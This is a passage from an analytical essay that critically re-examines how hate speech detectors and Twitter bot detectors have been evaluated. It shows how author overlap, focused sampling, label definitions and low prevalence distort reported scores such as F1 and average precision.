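An author-disjoint split can't make up for authors missing from the dataset, however. The user who wrote nearly all the racist tweets was in the training set every time, so these tests hardly measured racism detection. In one split, the most prolific author of sexist tweets was in the test set and wrote almost all of its hateful tweets, so the score shows how well other people's sexism predicts one person's. The share of hateful tweets in the test sets also varied, from 33% to 66%. The tests are good evidence that the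 systems depended on training data from the same authors, but 43.9 and 34.9 are poor estimates of how well they would perform on hate speech by many different people.

### Topic words and focused sampling

Separating authors also separates topics to some extent, because prolific authors return to the same subjects. Wiegand and colleagues examined topics directly by listing the words most strongly associated with abuse in the Waseem and Hovy tweets. "Commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the top four, because the search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a large part of those were sexist. In another Twitter collection, which began with a random sample, the top ten words were all insults, swear words or slurs.

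Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but when the researchers read the tweets, they judged at most 5% to be abusive. So at most one flag in 14 was correct, and the false positive rate was at least 68%.

The same classifier had a macro F1 of 80.5 in the usual cross-validation. The score fell to 74.7 when the researchers deleted 25 topic words that have nothing to do with abuse, and to 76.3 when they instead deleted the 17 search terms used to build the collection. These losses are smaller than the football test might suggest, but the researchers examined only the 100 words most associated with abuse and expect more biased words further down the list.

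They also compared six collections. For three of them, the creators started with a random sample and added posts likely to be abusive. The creators of the other three collected posts by search term or topic, which Wiegand and colleagues call focused sampling. "Explicit" in the table is the share of abusive posts that contain at least one word from a list of abusive words. The last column is the highest macro F1 in their results for each collection by a classifier trained on one of the other five.

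| Collection | Sampling | Explicit | Trained on the same collection | Best result when trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | Boosted random | 77% | 88.2 | 84.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Boosted random | 76% | 87.3 | 85.8 |
| Razavi (various sites) | Boosted random | 65% | 83.3 | 76.2 |
| Warner (various sites) | Focused | 51% | 71.8 | 66.1 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | Focused | 44% | 80.5 | 64.8 |
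| Kumar (Facebook) | Focused | 33% | 70.4 | 62.5 |

The Waseem and Hovy tweets show the largest fall, at almost 16 points. More than half of their abusive tweets contain no abusive word, which should make them hard to classify, yet a classifier trained on them scored about nine points higher than classifiers trained on the other two focused collections. Wiegand and colleagues attribute that advantage to bias in the data, and the advantage disappears in the last column, which supports their explanation. The table does not show that focused sampling alone makes classifiers transfer badly, because the abuse in the focused collections is also less explicit, and explicit abuse is easier to recognise in any dataset.

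### Training on more authors

Arango and colleagues also tested both systems on 9,000 tweets from a competition to detect hate speech against women and immigrants, which Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) describe in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. Of these tweets, 42% were hateful. F1 for the hateful class was 21.1 for Badjatiya and colleagues' system and 21.6 for Agrawal and Awekar's.

Arango and colleagues then tried to correct the training data. They limited each user to 250 tweets per class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. To bring in more authors, they added 1,430 hateful tweets from another collection, with the same limit per user. The new training set had 7,006 tweets, about half as many as before, but F1 for the hateful class rose to 52.8 and 62.3. They take this as further evidence that the distribution of authors matters.

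F1 for one class is a weak basis for that conclusion. Flagging all 9,000 tweets would score 59.2, a higher F1 than one of the two repaired systems achieved. The next table gives the other measures. Its false positive rates and last column are calculated from the published figures.

| | Badjatiya and colleagues, before | After | Agrawal and Awekar, before | After | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
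| Recall | 12.5% | 64.4% | 13.2% | 87.3% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 4.1% | 57.6% | 6.5% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Precision | 69.1% | 44.8% | 59.5% | 48.4% | 42.0% |
| F1, hateful class | 21.1 | 52.8 | 21.6 | 62.3 | 59.2 |
| Macro F1 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Accuracy | 60.8% | 51.7% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 42.0% |

After the repair, both systems flagged far more tweets and became less accurate. The false positive rate of the system by Badjatiya and colleagues rose slightly more than its recall, so it did not clearly get better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. The system by Agrawal and Awekar did get better at this, since its recall rose by 74 points and its false positive rate by only 61.

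It is also unclear how much of the change came from having more authors, because the added tweets were all hateful and raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, show that such a shift can change a classifier's results by itself. They trained a language model called BERT on Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets. They kept all 15,362 toxic comments in the training set and varied the number of normal ones. As they included more normal comments, the classifier caught fewer abusive tweets and let more harmless ones through. Macro F1 barely reflected this trade-off. It was 89.6 with equal numbers of toxic and normal comments and 89.9 with about ten normal comments for each toxic one.

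Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of each class, did not change the average scores. This makes it less surprising that Arango and colleagues got a higher F1 from half the data. Their result doesn't isolate the effect of authors, because the ratio of hateful to harmless tweets also changed.

Changing which normal comments are in the training set can reduce errors on both abusive and harmless posts. Over half of the Wikipedia comments were about topics such as editing and deleting articles, which rarely come up on Twitter. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed the normal comments on these topics and improved the results on every class of tweet. Recall rose from 26% to 30% on sexist tweets and from 35% to 40% on racist ones, both from the Waseem and Hovy collection, and the share of harmless tweets classified correctly rose from 96% to 97%. Macro F1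 on held-out Wikipedia comments stayed at 89, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to make the change.

The low recall on sexist and racist tweets was hard to see in the overall macro F1 of about 90, because the classifier did well on the most common kind of abuse. About 72% of the abusive tweets in the test set were of a general kind, mostly open insults and profanity, and the classifier caught 94% of those.

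The repaired collection of Arango and colleagues may also have a new flaw. Nearly half of its hateful tweets come from a source that supplied none of its harmless ones, so a classifier could learn to recognize the source instead of hate speech. Tests on this collection with no authors shared between training and test data gave macro F1 scores of 78.4 and 75.8, compared with 51.6 and 54.1 on the SemEval tweets. This shortcut would explain part of the difference, and separating authors does not prevent it.

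### Disagreement over labels

A system trained on one definition of hate will make apparent mistakes when tested on another. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, compare the labelling instructions. Waseem and Hovy counted a tweet as hateful if it used a racial or sexist slur or negatively stereotyped a minority, among other criteria. The SemEval instructions covered only hate speech against women and immigrants, and excluded language that was merely offensive. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, note that some of Waseem and Hovy's tweets would not count as hate speech under other researchers' definitions.

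Some of those tweets may have been criticism of sexism. Wiegand and colleagues name one of the two main sources of tweets labeled sexist as "Yes You're Sexist", and "#notsexist" was among the ten most common terms in the sexist class. The account may have been reposting other people's remarks to object to them.

Disagreement over labels surely explains part of the drop on SemEval, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Macro F1 was as low or lower on the author-disjoint splits, which used the same labels for training and testing. The errors on SemEval were also the opposite of what this disagreement should produce. A system that has learned to treat any slur as hateful should flag too much under a stricter definition, but these systems missed about 87% of the hateful tweets. The different targets are a better explanation for the misses, since most of the racist tweets in the training data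 were about Islam or Judaism and SemEval's were about immigrants. That difference comes from what the researchers collected, so it is selection bias as much as disagreement.

The SemEval tweets may be difficult to classify. Basile and colleagues report that the best of 69 English entries had a macro F1 of 65.1 and the next best 57.1, even though entrants could train on SemEval's own data. By that standard, the repaired systems' scores of 51.6 and 54.1 look respectable. However, the competition's English test set had only 3,000 tweets, so most or all of the 9,000 that Arango and colleagues used must have come from its training data, which may have been much easier. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* describes an entry with an F1 of about 81 on the training data and 36 on the official test.

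### Withheld author data

It is unknown whether a few prolific authors also wrote much of the SemEval data. Basile and colleagues collected tweets partly by downloading the histories of people they had identified as haters, which could easily have that result. They also replaced Twitter's identifiers with new numbers, so outsiders cannot group the tweets by author. When Arango and colleagues asked for the author information, the organisers declined, citing European data protection law and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language, not users.

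The privacy concern is reasonable. Replacing each author's name with a random code would allow author-disjoint splits, but anyone could find a tweet's author by searching for its text. The code would then link that person to all their other tweets in the collection. The organisers' other argument is weaker. If a detector is supposed to judge language, somebody has to check that it hasn't learned to recognise users instead, which requires knowing which tweets share an author.

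Organisers could do this check without releasing author data, either by making the author-disjoint split themselves and publishing only the two lists of tweets, or by reporting what share of the hateful tweets the most prolific authors wrote. A ready-made split would probably be more effective, since other researchers kept splitting Waseem and Hovy's collection at random after the pair disclosed in 2016 that nine users had written all its racist tweets.

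## Hate speech detectors tested on a random day of Twitter

The tests in the last section moved classifiers between collected datasets, so they could not show how well a detector works on ordinary tweets. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this on twelve random sets of 20,000 public tweets, all posted on 21 September 2022. Eight sets cover languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four cover countries where English is the main language on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. Offensive tweets are abusive or profane but do not attack anyone for belonging to a group.

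On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, or about 140 in each set of 20,000. The tweets were sampled at random, not collected by searching for slurs or downloading known offenders' histories, so the sample avoids the problem of a few authors writing most of the hate.

### Scores on three kinds of test data

Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available classifiers on the random tweets and on two kinds of curated data. The table shows the mean average precision as a percentage.

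| Test data | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Functional tests | 87.2% |
| Academic datasets | 40% |
| Random tweets | 9.4% |

A functional test is a short sentence written to check one specific ability of a classifier, such as distinguishing a slur used as an insult from the same slur quoted by someone objecting to it. HateCheck is the best-known collection of such tests for hate speech. The academic datasets are like those in the last section.

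Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance, but the gap varies widely around the average. Perspective, a widely used commercial service that rates text for toxicity, scored 40.1% on French academic data and 37.7% on random French tweets. The open-source Indonesian model fell from 90.2% to 3.5%.

### How rarity lowers average precision

These scores come from test sets with very different prevalence, and average precision depends on prevalence even if the classifier's error rates do not change. Take a classifier with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 2%. On a set that is 30% hateful, its precision is

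0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 91.5%

and on a set that is 0.7% hateful, it is

0.007 × 0.5 / (0.007 × 0.5 + 0.993 × 0.02) = 15.0%

The effect is easier to follow in odds. With P for precision and π, R and F as before,

P / (1 − P) = [π / (1 − π)] × (R / F)

Going from 30% to 0.7% divides the first factor on the right, and so the odds that a flag is correct, by about 61 at every threshold. Average precision also falls, by an amount that depends on how recall and the false positive rate change together.

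The same applies to the functional tests. More than two thirds of the English examples in HateCheck are hateful, so a classifier that ranked them at random would have an average precision of nearly 70%. The mean of 87.2% is therefore much less impressive than it looks beside 9.4%.

### The same comparison for Nigerian tweets

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, published enough detail to estimate how much of such a gap comes from the rarity of hate speech. The team collected 2.2 billion tweets by 2.8 million users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. They drew two separate random samples of 100 million tweets each, one for finding training examples and one for testing.

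The researchers chose the first 1,607 training tweets using 89 hateful keywords and 45 names for groups that are often attacked, such as the Fulani and the Igbo. They then had a model score the tweets available for training, labelled 100 of those it scored highest, retrained it with the new labels and repeated this 25 times. This added 2,405 tweets, many of which contained none of the keywords. About 28% of the whole training set was hateful.

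They then tested classifiers on three samples:

- a held-out tenth of the training set
- 1,965 tweets that at least one of ten trained models had scored highly, half of them hateful
- 29,999 random tweets, of which 49, or 0.16%, were hateful

The next table shows average precision for some of the classifiers. The top row gives the score of a random ranking, which equals the share of hateful tweets in each sample. The held-out figure for the model trained on US posts comes from its own dataset.

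| Classifier | Held-out | Top-scored | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 28% | 50% | 0.16% |
| mDeBERTaV3, trained on the Nigerian data | 29.2% | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on the Nigerian data | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| BERTweet, trained on the Nigerian data | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Average of 13 models trained on the Nigerian data | 73.8% | 81.9% | 20.9% |
| Perspective | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
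| GPT-3.5, without training | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| XLM-T, trained on US posts | 84.2% | 51.8% | 0.6% |

The second row is the most useful for understanding the metric. mDeBERTaV3 evidently learned nothing, because its score on each sample is almost exactly the share of hateful tweets in that sample. Its score is 29 points lower on the random tweets than on the held-out ones, even though it is no worse at detecting hate.

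Tonneau and colleagues suggest that the rarity of hate speech makes it harder to detect, which may also explain the gap for the working models. Their figures on human review make it possible to check this. If moderators read the 1% of random tweets that a supervised classifier scores highest, they find 60% of the hateful ones. If they read 10%, they find 76%. At 0.16% prevalence, these figures correspond to false positive rates of 0.9% and 9.9%.

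If the error rates were the same on a sample that was 28% hateful, average precision would be between 70% and 94%. The range is wide because the two points don't determine the rest of the curve. The stronger models scored about 83% on held-out data, near the middle of that range. The rarity of hate speech alone could therefore explain the drop from 83% to 34%, even if the classifier's error rates were no higher on real tweets than on held-out ones.

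That doesn't prove the error rates were the same. With 49 hateful tweets, a recall of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The random sample probably also had harder cases, since about 94% of its hateful tweets contained none of the search keywords, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets the researchers found by keyword. With training set size and the share of hate held constant, models trained on the more varied second part of the training set did better on random tweets than models trained on the keyword part. So narrow sampling does harm a classifier, but the difference between 83% and 34% doesn't measure how much.

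In the bottom row, the model trained on US posts scored 51.8% on the top-scored tweets, where guessing gives 50%. Half of these tweets are hateful, so rarity can't explain the low score. Using the model on Nigerian tweets did make it much less accurate. For example, it misclassified some tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

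### French and Indonesian

A similar check on *HateDay* requires more assumptions, because only the average precision is available for each test. If a classifier's scores for hateful and harmless texts each follow a bell curve, with the same spread, the distance between the two curves determines the classifier's average precision at any given prevalence of hateful texts. The average precision at one prevalence can then be converted into the value expected at another.

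The conversion also depends on the share of hate speech in the academic data. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau et al.) reports 31% for English datasets, but the share varies. The ranges below reflect different assumptions about prevalence.

| Classifier | Academic datasets | Expected from rarity alone | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, French | 40.1% | 1% to 6% | 37.7% |
| Open-source model, Indonesian | 90.2% | 4% to 34% | 3.5% |

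For French, the lower figure assumes that 30% of the academic data is hateful and the higher one assumes 10%. Both assume 0.7% on Twitter. Perspective scored far above both figures. Its score stayed the same even though a smaller share of the tweets was hateful, so it separated hateful from harmless texts much better on Twitter than on the academic data. By this calculation, it would have scored about 91% on the random French tweets if 30% of them had been hateful.

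The improvement makes sense because keyword searches fill academic datasets with harmless posts that resemble hate, while most random tweets are about something else. The academic annotators may also have labelled posts using a definition of hate that suited Perspective less well.

The Indonesian result is harder to interpret. If 30% of the academic data and 0.7% of the tweets are hateful, the rarity of hate speech on Twitter should have lowered the score only to about 34%, so the model must also have made many more errors there. But a later relabelling put the share of hateful Indonesian tweets at only 0.12%. If that figure is right and half of the academic data is hateful, the expected score is about 4%, close to the measured 3.5%. Rarity might therefore explain the entire drop, which is the largest in the paper.

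The bell-curve assumption is crude, and real scores may behave differently at the very top of the range, which determines most of the average precision when hate is rare. But the two examples show that average precision can fall sharply while error rates stay the same, and that it can also stay the same when error rates change a lot. The means of 40% and 9.4% have the same problem, and they can't be converted because the conversion is not linear and has to be done for each classifier before averaging.

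The researchers could have separated the effect of prevalence from the effect of harder cases by reporting AUC, or recall at a fixed false positive rate, for both kinds of data. They could also have given the harmless academic examples more weight until both sets had the same prevalence of hate speech. Without such a comparison, the paper shows that the classifiers have low precision on ordinary tweets, but not how much of the fall is due to harder cases.

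### Overlap with the training data

Some open-source classifiers may also have had an unfair advantage on the academic data because they were trained on some of it. Developers usually train hate speech models on public datasets, and several of the most downloaded models are named after their training dataset. One English model has "hatexplain" in its name, after a collection of US posts, and two German models are named after the GermEval and HASOC competitions.

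Tonneau and colleagues do not report removing the models' training examples from the academic data. Any overlap would be leakage. Even without overlap, a model trained on one part of a collection has an advantage on the rest, as with the Waseem and Hovy tweets. Either problem could have inflated the Indonesian model's 90.2%. Outsiders cannot check Perspective for either one because its training data is not public.

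### Offensive tweets and unfamiliar targets

According to *HateDay*, the classifiers performed poorly mainly because they confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones and because the groups that people attack on Twitter differ from those that academic datasets emphasise.

Evidence for the first cause comes from reading the tweets the classifiers scored highest. Offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5%, averaged across languages. The classifiers also misclassified tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it, and tweets whose meaning depended on context or an unusual spelling.

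Classifiers do mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones, but they may do so no more often on random tweets than in academic data. In the keyword part of the Nigerian training set, 17% of tweets were offensive and 33% hateful, or about one offensive tweet for every two hateful ones. In the random sample, only 1.6% were offensive and 0.16% hateful, or ten offensive tweets for each hateful one. A classifier that flagged the same share of offensive tweets in both samples would have about twenty times as many of these false alarms per hateful tweet on real traffic. Offensive tweets fill the top scores mainly because hateful tweets are so rare, so low prevalence largely explains this problem too.

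The mismatch in targets, by contrast, changes the hateful tweets themselves and can lower recall. A classifier trained mostly on attacks on one group may miss attacks on another. In the Nigerian study, XLM-T scored 62.0% on held-out tweets from a dataset about hate against Fulani herdsmen, but only 3.3% on the random sample. It scored 68.9% on the top-scored tweets, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers attribute its poor results to other types of hate, such as misogyny. Measuring this effect in *HateDay* would require recall for each target group at a fixed threshold, but with about 140 hateful tweets per set, many groups would have only a handful of examples.

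### A larger and stricter relabelling

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day. For each language and country, they labelled 30,000 random tweets and another 15,000 drawn in proportion to early likes, replies and reposts. The lead author also checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.

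Prevalence fell to 0.29% in the random language samples, probably partly because the definition was narrower. The updated *HateDay* dataset page lists one label that includes political hate and another that follows Twitter's own policy and excludes it. The 2026 study used the policy. The labels remain uncertain. Of 423 hateful tweets that the researchers sorted by votes, 169 had a vote from only one of the three annotators, so other hateful tweets probably received no votes and are still in the data as harmless.

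Perspective had the highest average precision in every language, ranging from 2% to 31% with a mean of about 15%. Comparing average precision between languages has the same problem as comparing it between datasets, because prevalence differs. The last column of this table divides average precision by prevalence to show roughly how much better than chance each ranking was.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision | Times better than chance |
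|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | 197 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | 65 |
| English | 58 | 11% | 57 |
| French | 181 | 31% | 51 |
| German | 74 | 12% | 49 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | 32 |

Tonneau and colleagues write that the classifiers did particularly badly in non-European languages. That holds for Arabic and especially for Turkish, which scored only 2%. Indonesian had lower average precision than German, but hate was half as common in its sample, and the ranking of Indonesian tweets was slightly better relative to chance. With as few as 32 hateful tweets in a language, none of these figures is precise.

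The researchers also tested a newer kind of classifier, the language model GPT-5.1, which was released three years after the tweets. They gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but its precision was still very low. The prompt may partly explain this. It included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, and it listed caste, age, disability and serious disease among the protected characteristics. The annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence, and it named only groups defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. A model that followed the prompt faithfully would have flagged some tweets that the annotators considered harmless, and because only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, even a small number of these would greatly reduce precision.

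Other researchers can't easily repeat the test with a better prompt or a later model. The dataset contains only tweet IDs and labels, to comply with Twitter's terms. Anyone who wants the text needs access to the platform, and some tweets have disappeared.

### The cost of human review

Low precision rules out removing tweets automatically, but a classifier can still help moderators decide what to read. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Because only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a moderator who read that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22. With the same recall and the same false positive rate of 3.1%, precision would be 87% on a test set that was 30% hateful, so a developer using such a set could easily believe the classifier was ready to remove tweets without review.

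Finding the other half of the hateful tweets takes much more reading. Nigerian Twitter has about 920,000 tweets a day, so reading the top 1% means reading 9,200 tweets, which *NaijaHate* considers feasible for a small team. Reading ten times as many raises recall only from 60% to 76%.

Moderators can do better if the aim is to reduce how many people see hate, because most hateful tweets get little attention. Two thirds of them had no likes, replies or reposts ten minutes after posting, and the most popular 11% received 80% of all early engagement with hate. In the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who read tweets in order of a score combining predicted hatefulness and early engagement. In the simulation, three people read each tweet, and each person read 100 tweets an hour.

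The moderation staff that Twitter reported in 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of it in all eight languages would cost an estimated 7.9% of the company's annual revenue, while reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. Preventing 80% of the engagement in English alone would cost about 1.3%. These estimates come from a single day of text-only tweets and assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and always recognise hate when they read it.

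## Bot detectors and the accounts they were tested on

Bot detectors judge whether an account is a bot, meaning that software operates it wholly or partly, though researchers disagree about how much automation counts. Social scientists use these detectors to remove bots from their data or to estimate how many took part in a political debate. The best-known detector is Botometer. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes its first version, which used more than a thousand features to measure how closely a Twitter account resembled known bots.

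A random sample of accounts is hard to label for a test set because bots that imitate people are difficult to recognize. Researchers have therefore mostly collected bots wherever they could identify some, and have often taken human accounts from other sources.

### How the datasets were built

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman et al., 2023) examined eleven public datasets of Twitter accounts. One of the most widely used, cresci-2017, has 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans. The bots include fake followers bought from online markets, accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome, and accounts that spammed job offers or Amazon links. Another 3,457 accounts, almost a third of the bots, advertised an app called Talnts (*Exploring social bots*, 2024).

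The humans in cresci-2017 came from a project on natural disasters. They had all tweeted the word "earthquake" and shown they were human by answering a question from an automated account.

Other datasets collected and labelled accounts differently. For caverlee-2011, researchers set up decoy accounts to attract spammers. For twibot-2020, researchers started from well-known users, followed the network outwards and paid crowd workers to label the accounts. For rtbust-2019, researchers labelled accounts that had retweeted Italian tweets, and identified the bots by suspicious timing.

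### Simple rules with high accuracy

Walsh reports in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* that Hays and colleagues originally wanted to study harmful information on Twitter and needed to remove the bots first. They ran an off-the-shelf model on a downloaded dataset, got 99% accuracy and assumed they had made a mistake.

They then tried decision trees, which label an account by a series of yes/no questions about its features. Each tree was limited to four questions per account and to the types of feature used by the best published model for that dataset. The table shows seven of the datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

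| Dataset | Questions per account, at most | Accuracy of the tree | Best published accuracy | Always guessing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 76% |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 96% | 99% | 91% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 54% |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 51% |

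In cresci-2017, knowing whether an account has ever tweeted "earthquake" is enough to classify it as a bot or a human. Hays and colleagues found a second question that works about as well, apparently whether the account has liked more than 16 tweets, a rule that Fast Company Middle East mentions in *New research*. In caverlee-2011, account creation date is an important feature. The researchers who built that dataset collected spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009, and few of these accounts were more than a month old when collection began, perhaps because Twitter kept suspending older ones.

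The trees fell short of the best models on some datasets. On yang-2013, where 91% of accounts are human, the tree had high accuracy but an F1 of only 0.71, against 0.90 for the best published model. The largest gap in accuracy was on rtbust-2019, but the best model there used the time between an account's retweets, which the trees did not have. The dataset's creators had also used timing to identify the bots, so that model's 93% accuracy may partly reflect how they chose the labels.

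### A one-question tree

The tree for twibot-2020 checks only whether Twitter had verified the account, and labels verified accounts human and all others bots. At the time, Twitter mainly verified well-known people and organisations. The tree had an accuracy of 82%, an F1 of 0.86 and a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 80%.

In a sample of 1,000 accounts with the dataset's ratio of bots to humans, 561 are bots and 439 are humans. An accuracy of 82% means 180 errors. The dataset's creators labelled every verified account human, so no bot is verified. A rule that labels every unverified account a bot therefore catches every bot, and its 180 errors must all be unverified humans. The other 259 humans, or 59% of the 439, are verified. These counts give an F1 of 2 × 561 / (2 × 561 + 180) = 0.86 and a balanced accuracy of about 80%, which match the published figures.

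Suppose that 15% of the accounts on Twitter are bots and 1% of the humans are verified. Out of 10,000 accounts, the tree correctly labels the 85 verified humans, but it labels the other 8,415 humans as bots along with all 1,500 actual bots. Its precision is 15% and its accuracy 16%. Hays and colleagues don't recommend using this tree, but the best published model was only five percentage points more accurate on the same dataset, and it may have relied on the same difference between bots and humans. Even a model without the verification mark as an input could get much of the same information from follower counts.

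The high share of verified humans probably comes from how the researchers collected and labelled the accounts. Well-known people tend to follow one another, so a search that starts from well-known users will find many more of them. The researchers also discarded accounts on which the crowd workers disagreed too much, but exempted verified accounts from this step.

### Testing on a dataset left out

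A simple rule with high accuracy could mean that bots really are easy to recognise. If so, a detector trained on some datasets should also work on others. Hays and colleagues tested this with ten of the datasets by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on nine and testing it on the tenth. The random forest used at most four features: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and Twitter lists.

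Balanced accuracy was between 71% and 83% on held-out accounts from the training datasets. On seven of the ten left-out datasets, it was between 52% and 62% (guessing gives 50%). It was higher on midterm-2018 (77%), cresci-2015 (83%) and cresci-2017 (84%). The last two scores are weak evidence that detectors transfer, because both datasets contain the same purchased fake followers, so those accounts are still in the training data when either dataset is left out.

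The forest also made different kinds of error on different datasets. The published figures for yang-2013 imply that it caught nearly all the bots but also flagged about three quarters of the humans. On twibot-2020 it missed roughly two thirds of the bots, so a single change to the flagging threshold would not fix the errors on both datasets.

These scores are based on only four features, while Botometer uses a thousand, so they do not show how well Botometer transfers. Hays and colleagues think it implausible that a more powerful model would do much better, but they did not test one. They also assumed every dataset's labels were correct, and part of the drop may come from differences in how the datasets define bots.

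Another test mostly avoids the disagreement over labels. The researchers trained small decision trees to tell which of seven datasets a spam bot came from, and the trees were right 97% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which gives each dataset equal weight, was 75%, compared with 14% for guessing. For humans from six datasets, balanced accuracy was 43%, compared with 17% for guessing. The datasets evidently contain quite different accounts even when the labels agree. Narrow sampling is therefore the better explanation for most of the near-perfect scores. A detector can get such a score because the bots and humans in its dataset are easy to separate, even if it can't detect bots reliably in general. Datasets of malicious prompts have the same weakness.

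### The dataset creators' reply

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) object to several of these arguments in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They are not neutral, since Cresci helped build several of the datasets, and Yang and co-author Menczer helped develop Botometer. They argue that comparing a trivial classifier fitted to one dataset with a general-purpose detector is unfair, particularly if the classifier uses a feature such as verification that helped determine the labels.

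Hays and colleagues used the trees to find out what made the datasets easy, and a feature tied to the labels is what such a test should find. That would be a good objection if they had offered the trees as better detectors. They also compared each tree with the highest score they could find for that dataset, which could have come from a specialised model.

Cresci and colleagues have a stronger argument about where the bias comes from. Bots usually belong to botnets, groups that one operator creates for one purpose, so they resemble each other. Nobody knows how many botnets are still hidden, which makes a representative sample of bots practically impossible. This explains why the bots in a dataset are so uniform, but not why all the humans in cresci-2017 had tweeted about earthquakes, since researchers can sample humans much more broadly.

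Cresci and colleagues also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors trained on labelled accounts. Other methods look for groups of accounts that act in coordination, and these results provide little evidence about how well those methods work. But the two papers agree on the main conclusion. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is nowhere near solved, and that accuracy on held-out accounts is only a proxy for accuracy on unknown bots.

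### Botometer on politicians and declared bots

Botometer gives each account a score from 0 to 1, and many researchers count every account above some threshold as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested this practice on 4,134 accounts that they thought should be easy to classify. They collected version 3 scores every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019. The last column shows the share of accounts that scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another.

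| Group | Accounts | Crossed 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots from public lists, mostly self-declared | 928 | 27.2% |
| German-language bots | 27 | 22.2% |
| Bots labelled by Botometer's developers | 699 | 13.9% |
| Humans labelled by Botometer's developers | 1,462 | 3.1% |
| German politicians | 516 | 7.4% |
| US politicians | 502 | 0.6% |

The table shows that the date of collection can change some results. But a single unusual day in three months is enough for a bot to cross the threshold, so the table does not mean that 27% of the listed bots would get a different label if a researcher repeated a study a week later.

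Averaged over the three months, Botometer's scores separated the 928 listed bots from US politicians with an AUC of 0.93, but from German politicians with an AUC of only 0.77. Both tests used the same bots, so the whole difference comes from the human accounts. Botometer's developers had reported an AUC of 0.94 on their own data, which is close to the US result but well above the German one. On the accounts that the developers had labelled, some of which were in Botometer's training data, the AUC was 0.86.

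Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, an estimate from Botometer's developers, and applied a threshold of 0.76. With all six groups combined, precision was 59% and recall 20%. With only German politicians and the listed bots, precision was 24% and recall 10%. These figures imply that about 2.5% of the humans in the combined sample, and 5% to 6% of the German politicians, scored above the threshold.

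The 0.76 threshold came from a German study, which had estimated that 9.9% of the followers of party accounts were social bots. If Botometer misclassified human followers as often as it did German politicians, more than 5% of followers would have scored above the threshold even if none were bots. The rate for ordinary followers could be lower. It could also be higher if many of them rarely tweet, since most of the misclassified politicians were inactive.

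Resampling changes the prevalence but not the kinds of account in the test, so the 59% is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole. About two fifths of the humans were politicians, and more than half of the bots came from public lists. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser plausibly expect bots that hide their automation to be harder to detect, but a detector trained on spammers might catch a disguised spammer more easily than a harmless account that posts generated art. The test is good evidence that error rates vary between groups, but it does not measure them for groups it left out.

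### The developers' advice

Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 of the accounts that had scored above 0.76 and found only one that was partly automated. It copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Automation therefore explains almost none of these false positives.

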